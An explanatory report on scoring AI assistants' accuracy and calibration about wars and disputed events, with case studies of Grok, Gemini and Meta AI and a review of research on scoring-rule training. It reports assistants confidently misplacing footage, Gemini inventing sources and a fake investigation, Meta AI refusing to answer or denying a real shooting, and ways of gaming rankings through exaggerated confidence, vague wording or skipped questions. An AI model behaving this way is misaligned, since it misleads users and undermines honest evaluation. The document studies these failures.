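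Forum AI's rule on sources would cause problems in a dispute between governments. Its judges look for citations of foreign state-controlled media, which appeared in 15% of all answers and 35% of those on foreign policy. Some were plainly odd, such as Claude citing the Chinese tabloid *Global Times* on the US form of government. But a good answer about the grain terminal has to report the southern government's denial, and the southern state news agency may be the best source for it. A judge should ask whether the answer cites the agency as evidence of what the government said or of whose missile it was.

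The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave biased or inaccurate information with misleading confidence. But Forum AI does not score confidence separately, so its results cannot show whether the assistants hedged their false claims more than their true ones.

Forum AI's ranking also conflicts with the one from the BBC questions. Forum AI found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. On the BBC questions, Suzgun and colleagues had ranked Grok second of six and GPT-5 fifth. The two audits used different questions and probably different versions of the products, which may account for much of the reversal. The unit of scoring also matters. Forum AI counts answers with any error, so an assistant can improve its score by writing less. An assistant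 that gets each claim right 95% of the time, as Grok did on the BBC questions, will make at least one error in 43% of answers that contain 11 claims, if the errors are independent.

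## What assistants said during real events

When a war breaks out, users rather than auditors decide what to ask AI assistants and when. Anyone can read many of the answers on the social network X, where people have been able since March 2025 to tag Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and get a public reply.

### One fake airport and 312 replies

A large collection of AI replies about a breaking event comes from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published that month by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council (a US policy group), covers 12 to 15 June. Grok published about 450,000 posts over those days, and a sorting process using GPT-4.1 marked nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict. Almost half of the conflict-related posts dealt with misinformation and verification.

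Many users asked about the same AI-generated video of a bombed airport, which reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it claimed it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Grok contradicted him, but people kept asking. They tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies.

Grok's replies about a video of a damaged airport contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* quotes one reply, "The video likely shows real damage", and another, "likely not authentic". Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok justified some of these locations by citing text that did not appear in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Others attributed the damage to a real missile attack on Tel Aviv's airport by Yemen's Houthi movement on 4 May.

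At first, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport, or 34% counting those that named another airport. Then a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, appeared under the post. The earliest screenshot of it is from 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and cited it 67 times to say that the video was not authentic, although some later replies still called the footage real. DFRLab reports that accuracy improved but gives no percentage for the period after the note.

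Time stamps therefore need to be accurate to the minute, because an archive that recorded only the date would mix two different tasks. At 2:38 Grok had to assess the video itself or report that it couldn't, but at 2:40 it only had to find and repeat a correction, as in Full Fact's second round of questions.

Grok also made mistakes when it cited good sources. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it said several times that the footage was real and cited reporting by CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. The reports that missiles had hit the city were accurate, but they did not show that this video was genuine. A grader who checked only whether the cited pages supported the account of the strikes might have missed the error.

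### What inconsistency costs

A simplified model shows how much the disagreement between replies matters. Suppose every reply about the airport had been a flat yes or no, with 31% saying that the damage was real. The claim is false, so each "yes" has a Brier score of 1 and each "no" a score of 0. The average is

0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.31

If Grok had instead told everyone that there was a 31% chance the damage was real, every reply would have scored 0.31², or 0.096. The average probability would have been the same, but the average score would have been lower by 0.214, which is the variance of the flat replies (0.31 × 0.69). Variance also raised the score of a vague hedge when readers disagreed about its meaning, but here it comes from differences between the replies themselves.

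The penalty would have been just as large if the video had been real. The flat replies would then have averaged 0.69 and the steady 31% would have scored 0.476, again a difference of 0.214. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 either way, which is better than the flat replies in this model, even though more than two thirds of them are right.

Grok's replies often contained hedges, which reduce the penalty for inconsistency. If "likely shows real damage" means an 80% probability that the video was real and "likely not authentic" means 20%, the average score falls to 0.226. A steady reply at the same average probability, about 39%, would have scored 0.149, so inconsistency added 0.077. A steady 31% is not a particularly good answer either, because Grok could have scored 0 by saying the video was fake.

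An evaluator who saved one early reply would have had about a 31% chance of recording a wrong answer and concluding that Grok had mistaken the fake for real. With ten replies, the estimated error rate would still have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Users also worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the variation.

Grok's answers varied much less on another claim. On 13 June, a post claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was secretly working for Israel and had found safety there. It drew more than four million views, although its author had earlier posted the same thing as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. On 24 June, Iranian media showed Qaani at a rally in Tehran. This was strong evidence that he had not taken refuge in Israel, but it could not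 show whom he worked for.

People who asked about Qaani got consistent answers, but consistent answers can still score poorly. The five invented readers described earlier took "This cannot be verified" to mean anything from 30% to 70%. On those readings, such a reply would get a Brier score of 0.27, not much better than the 0.31 for flat and contradictory answers. A better reply would have mentioned the April Fool's post and called the claim very unlikely.

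Other assistants faced similar questions in the same war, but much less is recorded about their answers. NPR showed ChatGPT and Gemini an image that supposedly came from the conflict. Both correctly said that it did not, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Claude said it couldn't authenticate the image, which avoided the error but gave the user no information about it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

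On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force that operates alongside Iran's regular army, and had once been part of that base. Unlike the dispute over the airport video, the question of who had fired could not be settled by looking at a picture.

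The evidence on that question arrived over several months.

- 28 February to 2 March: Iran blamed the United States and Israel. The US military's Central Command said it was looking into the incident, while Israel's military said it was "not aware" of any operations there. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, reported these statements for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.
- 4 March: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that the US military was investigating.
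- 5 March: Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Arab News' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* (2026) carries the story. The version in Bangor Daily News (2026) adds that the officials did not rule out new evidence that would clear the United States.
- 7 March: President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran."
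- 8 March: Iran's Mehr News Agency released a video of a cruise missile hitting the base next to the school. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, the investigative group Bellingcat identified it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.
- 9 March: Trump said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the investigation's results.
- 11 March: The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated data that labelled the school a military target.
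- 13 March: Hegseth told reporters that a command investigation would take "as long as necessary". Al-Monitor (2026) carries a Reuters report that this type of inquiry usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action.
- April: the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.
- Late June: Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The Associated Press quotes him in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).
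- 13 July: 24 senators demanded the report's release, as Senator Cortez Masto's office's *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing* (2026) announced.
- 15 October: Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after November's midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.
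- 20 October: Hegseth said the investigation was still going on and that the results would come out when the time was right, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency.

No final report appears to have come out since. DeCamp also cites an earlier Bloomberg investigation that found Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. That knowledge does not affect what an assistant should have said on 28 February, because no web search could have found it.

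### What Grok and Gemini answered

Users asked Grok about a video from the school showing a damaged building, smoke and a crowd. Chandra collected three incompatible answers that Grok gave on 1 March.

In its first answer, Grok placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, where the Taliban attacked a school in December 2014. When a user objected that the footage in its source looked different, Grok replied that the details "all match exactly" and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school."

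The second reply placed the video in Kabul, after an attack on a girls' school in May 2021. Grok noted that news of the Minab strike came only from Iranian state media, "with no independent verification possible". That was a reasonable ground for doubting the strike, but it didn't support Grok's claim that the clip came from Afghanistan and was "recycled from that old hoax". The reply began "Yes, it's true", so the user may have suggested Kabul in the question.

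Later that day, Grok told other users that the footage did come from Minab. It cited the Spanish news agency EFE and Iran's state broadcaster, and wrote, "It matches 100% with today's event." When people accused it of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification".

A good assistant should change its answer when new evidence arrives. The problem is that the earlier answers were too certain. If Grok had first said that the video resembled footage from Peshawar but that it hadn't found a match, a later switch to Minab would have been an ordinary correction.

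Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service run by ASL19, also found that Grok placed the Minab footage in Peshawar. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, published on 27 March, describes a similar problem with a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Iran's foreign minister posted the photo days after the strike, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Some of Grok's replies placed the graves in Jakarta, Indonesia, while others gave a different explanation.

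Gemini made the same kind of mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, dated 17 March, summarizes a *Guardian* report that Gemini and Grok had identified the photograph as showing a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers used satellite images and other visual evidence to confirm that it showed graves for the victims in Minab.

In the airport case in June 2025, Grok accepted a fake as real. In March 2026 it made the opposite errors, dismissing real footage as old. Suspicion was understandable, because this war produced an extraordinary number of fakes. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify saying on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated material. An assistant that became more suspicious of every war video would accept fewer fakes but dismiss more real footage, and it would score better on a test made up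 entirely of false claims.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. ASL19 describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. When a user asked about it in English, Grok wrongly called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel. When a user asked in Arabic, Grok wrongly linked it to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words in the question.

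*Worse than useless* (2026), a post on the personal blog woborders.blog, gives the most detailed record of an answer about the cause. The blogger describes asking Gemini 3 about the strike on the morning of 1 March. Gemini described an underground "missile city" beside the school, with coordinates, troop numbers and details of satellite images. When the blogger asked for links to those images, it gave links that did not work or did not show what it had described, including one to an invented *New York Times* investigation.

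Partway through the conversation, Gemini wrote that the school had been "caught in the blast radius or mistakenly targeted". The second explanation is close to what the military's preliminary inquiry later found. A few replies later, Gemini dropped that explanation and said that the missile had hit the gate of the base and that "the blast radius was sufficient to level the school's primary structural supports". The blogger had supplied nothing to justify the change. The final version misrepresents the event by making the school an accidental casualty of an accurate strike on the base.

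Gemini did better, however, on the question of who fired. It treated the school's destruction as a result of the American operation, as the preliminary finding later did. A single grade for the whole conversation would hide either the correct attribution or the invented cause.

### Three claims that resolve separately

An ordinary question such as "What happened at the school in Minab?" covers at least three claims: where the footage came from, who fired and how many people died. Each has its own resolution date and degree of certainty.

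| Claim | Best available resolution | Date | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viral video came from the school in Minab | True | By 2 March | High |
| US forces struck the school | Provisionally true | 11 March | Strong evidence, but no final finding |
| At least 150 people died | True | By 2 July | High |
| More than 168 people died | Probably false | By 2 July | Moderate |

The origin of the footage was the easiest question to settle. Chandra reported on 2 March that the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building in the video to a location in Minab, and that the BBC had verified clips from the scene. Anyone could repeat the comparison with satellite images without having to trust either side, so graders can score Grok's answers without waiting for the Pentagon. If readers took the replies about Peshawar and Kabul to mean there was a 2% chance that the video came from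 Minab, each of those replies has a Brier score of 0.96, while the last reply scores close to 0.

Responsibility is harder to settle. Several outlets reported the preliminary finding on 11 March. The Intercept relied on two US officials, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites one. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two sources on the old data. All these reports rely on unnamed officials describing the same internal inquiry, so they should count as one piece of evidence about what it had found, not as independent confirmation.

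Separately, the *Times* used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to show that a precision strike had hit the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reports that analyses by Human Rights Watch, CNN and the BBC also pointed to the United States. The Tomahawk video is indirect evidence, because it shows the missile hitting the base while smoke seems to rise from the school. It places American missiles next to the school that day, but a conclusion about who hit the school also requires the other evidence.

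The rule written for the grain terminal would leave this claim unsettled, because the accused military investigated itself and has published no final report. But a military's preliminary finding against itself deserves more trust than one that clears it, and the visual evidence is consistent with the finding here. Interim findings should stay out of the main score, so the fairest treatment is to give the claim a separate score labeled provisional.

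In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by September Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. An answer that blamed AI could therefore have scored badly against a label set in March and well against one set in September. The finding about who fired did not change over that period.

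The reported death toll has changed the most. On the first day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and later 168. On 11 March, OPB reported at least 165, while the *Times* cited Iranian officials for a figure of at least 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, then spent months identifying the victims. By 2 July, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, it had named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168.

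Any death toll in this range makes "at least 150 people died" true, but "at least 160 people died" is still unsettled. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said early on that the strike had killed 150 students. An answer that changed this to "150 people" would have been right by accident, because the ambassador's claim does not fit Airwars' count. Even if all 11 possible victims whom Airwars had not named were children, the total number of children killed would be 134.

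An answer's score can still depend on which source researchers use. In September, ASL19 gave the toll as 160 children and five staff members. That total of 165 falls within Airwars' range, but Airwars named 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Researchers who had not chosen a source in advance could score the same claim about the number of children as correct or incorrect.

### Scoring three first-day answers on responsibility

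None of these collections contains a proper set of first-day answers to the question "Did US forces strike the school?", so the three below are invented. Their probabilities are what a careful reader might infer from the wording. The scores assume that the preliminary finding holds, and the last column shows how they would change if a final report reversed it.

| Constructed answer, 28 February | Probability of US responsibility | Brier score if true | Log score if true | Brier score if reversed |
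|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no sign of an American strike. The story looks like a hoax." | 0.05 | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| "Iran blames the US and Israel. It is too early to say whether US forces did it." | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| "It was probably an American strike on the base next door, but nobody has confirmed this." | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The third answer does best under both rules if the United States was responsible. Its expected Brier score is better than the second answer's when the chance of US responsibility is above 65%, and on current evidence it is well above that. The provisional ranking therefore seems unlikely to change, though the exact scores could.

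The first answer is close to something Grok posted on 1 March: "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school". Readers would probably take this flat denial to mean that the chance of such a strike was below 5%. However, Grok wrote it in an argument about a video, not in answer to a question about who was responsible.

It is less clear whether the third answer was also the best judgement on 28 February. The United States and Israel were both bombing Iran that day. If the evidence had justified 90% confidence that one of them had hit the school, but had not indicated which, the right probability for the United States would have been 45%, and the cautious second answer would have been closer to it. There was some weak evidence that it was the United States, because Central Command promised to look into the incident while the Israeli military said it was not aware of any operation there. An assistant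 that gave the United States 80% may have reasoned well, or it may simply have picked the larger military.

Asking about all the suspects would help to separate these possibilities. One assistant might give 50% to the United States, 35% to Israel and 15% to an Iranian missile. Another might give 50% to the United States and 50% to an Iranian missile, a rumour that was circulating at the time. On the single question about US forces, both score 0.25. On the version of the Brier score for several explanations, which runs from 0 to 2, the first scores

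(0.5 − 1)² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395

and the second scores 0.5. The second assistant gave more weight to a single wrong suspect. In this case it was the story that would have cleared both attackers.

### Meta's assistant and the Trump rally shooting

On 13 July 2024, a gunman opened fire at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding Donald Trump in the ear, killing a spectator and seriously injuring two other people. Meta had its assistant, Meta AI, give a generic reply that it could not provide information about the shooting.

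On 30 July, after screenshots had spread online, the Meta executive Joel Kaplan wrote that Meta's assistant had given incorrect answers in a small number of cases, including some that denied the event had happened. He explained that chatbots are unreliable about events after their training, especially when early reports conflict, and acknowledged that Meta should have updated the answers sooner.

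Refusing to discuss the whole subject treats every claim about it as equally uncertain, but some facts about the shooting were clear much sooner than others. Television cameras recorded it, so it was clear within minutes that someone had shot at Trump. The FBI named the gunman the next morning. What had struck Trump's ear remained in dispute until 26 July, when the FBI said that it was a bullet, either whole or in fragments. An assistant could reasonably have declined to name the gunman on the first night, and declined for almost two weeks to say what had hit Trump, but it had no good reason not to confirm that there had been a shooting.

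The average score can make the denials look unimportant. Suppose that Meta AI refused to answer 98% of questions about whether the shooting had happened and denied it in the other 2%, and that graders read a refusal as 50%. The average Brier score would be

0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.265

Almost all of that comes from the refusals. The denials add only 0.015 compared with refusing every time, although they are far more harmful. Evaluators should therefore report confident errors separately, alongside the average. The 2% is invented because Meta did not publish a figure for its "small number".

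Meta's approach is now mainly of historical interest because assistants with web search rarely refuse questions about the news, as NewsGuard's audits showed. The Minab answers show what can happen when an assistant answers but finds little in its search or misreads a picture.

### What a collection of mistakes leaves out

Three screenshots of contradictory answers show that an assistant can contradict itself, but not how often it does. Chandra mentions that Grok repeated the Kabul answer several times on 1 March. The article gives no count of the replies about Kabul, Peshawar and Minab, so nobody can use it to calculate an average score for the day.

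People are also more likely to save a shocking answer than a dull one. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and users are ten times as likely to post a wrong answer as a right one. Users would then post 100 wrong answers for every 90 right ones, so about 53% of the posted answers would be wrong, and a reader browsing them would think the assistant was wrong more often than right.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, published in September 2026, probably leans the other way, toward correct answers. It covers Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, which had begun tracing the Minab footage within hours. It counted 147 such replies on 28 February and 214 the next day. By the ceasefire on 8 April there were 560, in 17 languages. Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings about the school, so some users got a correct, sourced answer on the same day that others read about Peshawar.

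ASL19 did not grade all 560 replies, so 560 is not a count of correct answers. Replies that cite a fact-checker are also more likely to be right than those that don't, and ASL19 has an interest in showing that chatbots use its work. Combining its count with Chandra's examples would not produce an error rate, because both collections leave out replies that cited no fact-checker and drew no complaint.

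The incident database has a similar limit, because the number of entries about an assistant depends partly on how many journalists have written about it. The entry on the graves photograph, for example, rests on a single newspaper report. Reporters can find Grok's mistakes by searching X, while most conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are private. Grok's prominence in the record from Minab is therefore weak evidence that it did worse than the others.

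The blogger's conversation with Gemini is more useful than a screenshot because its full transcript, including the questions, is available. It shows how a vague remark about a nearby base grew into a detailed false account. But it is only one conversation, and the blogger kept asking for details that Gemini did not have. Someone who asked a single question might have received a much shorter and better answer.

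The airport study comes closest to a proper sample, because DFRLab examined hundreds of replies to the same post instead of picking the strange ones. Its 31% is a valid rate for that video before the correction, but not Grok's error rate for the war, since the researchers had reason to choose a viral video that had produced contradictory answers. More than 170 replies about Qaani showed no such contradiction.

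Researchers could still collect all of Grok's surviving public replies about Minab, right and wrong, and grade them before the Pentagon publishes its report. The other assistants' answers from 28 February are mostly in private chat histories, and any that neither users nor companies kept cannot be scored.

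## What happens when models are trained or ranked on such scores

Developers can also use a score to train a model. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer against the outcome, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. So far researchers have mostly done this with forecasts, which resolve in large numbers and on known dates.

### Five scoring rules as rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model read summaries of articles published before a cut-off date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. The researchers trained five versions, changing only the proper scoring rule used as the reward. The rules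 were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across ten groups of forecasts, between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. The last column shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

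| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |

All five trained versions beat the untrained model. In the training set, 27% of the events happened, and always answering 27% would have scored 0.204 on the test. Relative to that baseline, the untrained model has a skill score of 0.09 and the Brier-trained model has 0.19.

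Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. Less bias accounted for more than half of the improvement under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often, so much of what they learned was that most developments people ask about do not happen. A model that learned the same thing would tend to give wartime accusations low probabilities too.

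### Why equally proper rules train different models

All five rules give the best expected score to an honest probability. But during training the model writes eight answers to each question, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. How much an answer's likelihood changes depends on how far its reward is from the average, which varies with the shape of the scoring rule.

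The table shows how far apart the rewards are when two attempts at the question gave slightly different probabilities to an event that happened. The rules use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| The two attempts | Log | Brier | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The log score separates the first pair more than five times as strongly as the second, while Beta(8,8) barely distinguishes 5% from 15%. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so good forecasts are often low, which probably helps explain why Beta(8,8) improved the model least. With unlimited data and training, the rules should lead to the same forecasts, but these models were trained for only 200 steps.

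The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so some of the differences are due to chance. When the researchers ran the log and Brier versions three times each, the average Brier score was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, which reversed their order in the main comparison. The three Brier runs alone ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log reward was still better calibrated on average (0.043 versus 0.066, where lower is better), although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

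One lasting difference was that the Brier-trained models extracted more information from the articles, while the log-trained ones were less biased and less noisy. Low noise matters for a public assistant because each user usually sees only one answer. Grok's contradictory replies about the airport video showed the harm inconsistency can do.

### Later outcomes as the training signal

The training method comes from an earlier paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which uses two models. The predictor, the model being trained, is given only news from before the cut-off. The resolver, a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened, without access to the prediction. Nobody has to label examples by hand. The researchers don't have to wait for outcomes either, because they use events that have already resolved, all of them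 after the predictor's original training ended.

Training Qwen3-32B in this way on 5,120 questions, with the log score as the reward, improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. A model from the same family, seven times as large but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the original model scored 0.239, so the improvement did not come only from averaging out noise. However, the original model was hardly better than always saying 50%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

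Researchers could apply the method to the grain terminal by giving the predictor the pages from ten o'clock on 3 March and the resolver the inquiry's report. But *Future-as-Label* discards any example that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence. For disputed events, that would remove many of the hardest cases, and the model would pick up any bias in which events get investigated.

Mistakes by the resolver would also do more harm. Turtel and colleagues argue that such mistakes only add noise, since the resolver never sees the predictions. That is reasonable for an election result, but in a dispute, a resolver that reads mostly repetitions of the northern accusation will tend to mark it as true, and the predictor will learn to favor whichever side gets more coverage. Accepting only published inquiries would prevent this, but would leave far fewer than 5,120 examples. A two-year inquiry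 may also report after developers have replaced the model, and the replacement's training data may include coverage of the event.

The later study's forecasting prompt would also need rewriting, because it includes the instruction to "treat established facts in the context as true", and at ten o'clock the two governments dispute which facts are established.

### Whether calibration carries over to facts

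The most direct evidence that training on forecasting questions improves calibration on other kinds of questions comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 50,000 short-answer forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and asked for an answer and a probability each time. Afterwards the model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. None of these tests involves forecasting, and the model took them without search results.

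Training on other subjects can have a similar effect. The model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* learned calibration only from mathematics, yet its confidence on SimpleQA became about as well calibrated as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It got very few of the answers right, so it had become better at recognising when it didn't know the answer.

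But models can lose much of this precision on questions unlike those they were trained on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on questions that required two paragraphs of evidence, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. This resembles breaking news more than most tests do, because the model had to notice when evidence was missing. Its calibration error was 0.03 on new questions of the same kind and averaged 0.21 on six other question sets. That was still about half the untrained model's 0.40, while ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, raised the error to 0.46.

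Two other papers found less transfer. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a training method that had an advantage on trivia questions lost it on biomedical ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimating a model's confidence from its internal activity gave highly inconsistent results when transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. It seems fair to expect forecast training to make a model less overconfident about disputed facts, but not to expect that claims it rates 70% likely will be true 70% of the time.

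The task in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is closer to a factual dispute, because models judge whether evidence supports a claim. Training with proper scoring rules improved their calibration and their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. All three trained models scored better than a constant guess of 50% in every scientific field tested, though that baseline is easy to beat. Scientific evidence also differs from the statements of two governments that may be lying.

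### From a number to a paragraph

None of these forecasting experiments scores the prose a user would read. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A model could therefore learn to answer 60% when asked for the probability that a southern missile hit the terminal, and still state it as fact in an ordinary conversation.

The reasons a model gives may not match its forecast either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting that remained overconfident. In 23% of the cases where removing articles from its evidence changed the forecast most, the written reasoning did not change accordingly. When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the reasoning failed to disclose its influence only 2.9% of the time. Readers of a prose answer about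 the grain terminal could get a sensible probability with a misleading explanation of it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method for directly adjusting an answer's wording to change how confident it sounds. On one measure of mismatch, the average error fell in all nine combinations of three training sets and three test sets, though by very different amounts. Those sets have answer keys, so the method still needs testing on attributed claims in breaking news.

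### When the model also has to name the culprit

Turtel and colleagues' models put a probability on a claim that somebody else wrote. A user who asks "Who did it?" wants the assistant to supply the name too, and that changes the incentives. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right and it says so honestly, its expected reward is

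p − p(1 − p) = p²

This reward always favours the answer most likely to be right, but it barely separates an unlikely guess from a useless answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p² points on average, so a guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01, while a useless answer given with zero confidence earns 0. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Adding another point for a correct answer raised the average to p + p², or 0.11 for the same guess, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

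That is an improvement for forecasting, because naming a prime minister at 10% confidence does no harm and is sometimes right. Naming a country as the attacker at 10% confidence is riskier, especially if somebody repeats the answer without the number. A developer training an assistant for breaking news might prefer the reward that produced more "Unknown" answers.

The log score can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. If every answer receives its log score and a correct answer earns 1 extra point, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19. Naming somebody who certainly did not do it, with zero confidence, earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward unless the honest one has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a scoring rule with a limited penalty.

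### How good AI forecasters have become

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between the best AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The professional team had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

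AI systems probably also match top human forecasters on another benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has run a comparable test on who was responsible for a past event. Still, it would be surprising if models this good at weighing news could not give a reasonable probability for the grain terminal when asked.

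### Gaming a public ranking

Companies want their assistants to rank first, and a proper scoring rule does not fully remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence. Suppose two assistants both estimate a 70% chance that a claim is true, and one reports 70%. If the other reports 80%, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, but it beats its rival if the claim is true, which has a 70% chance. The advantage of exaggerating shrinks as the number of independent claims grows. Organisers can reduce it further by publishing margins of error and declaring ties, though a tie will get less attention than a single winner.

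Vague wording is another way to avoid being marked wrong. Averaging the score over several readers' interpretations penalises vagueness, but organisers have to pay the readers. This is harder in training, where each of Turtel and colleagues' models produced about 51,000 answers. An AI reader could handle that many, but the model might learn phrases that that reader misjudges. Forethought suggests occasionally varying the evaluation methods so that developers cannot optimise for a fixed test. Scores from different rounds are then comparable only if the organisers regrade the old answers with the new method.

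An assistant can also skip the questions it would probably get wrong. Lu found that two DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered because of censorship in DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek-V3 still ranked just ahead of Claude 3.6 Sonnet, 0.180 to 0.181 (lower is better). Counting each refusal as a 50% forecast would move DeepSeek-V3 to about 0.182 over the main set of 334 questions and reverse the order, although the gap is far too small to matter.

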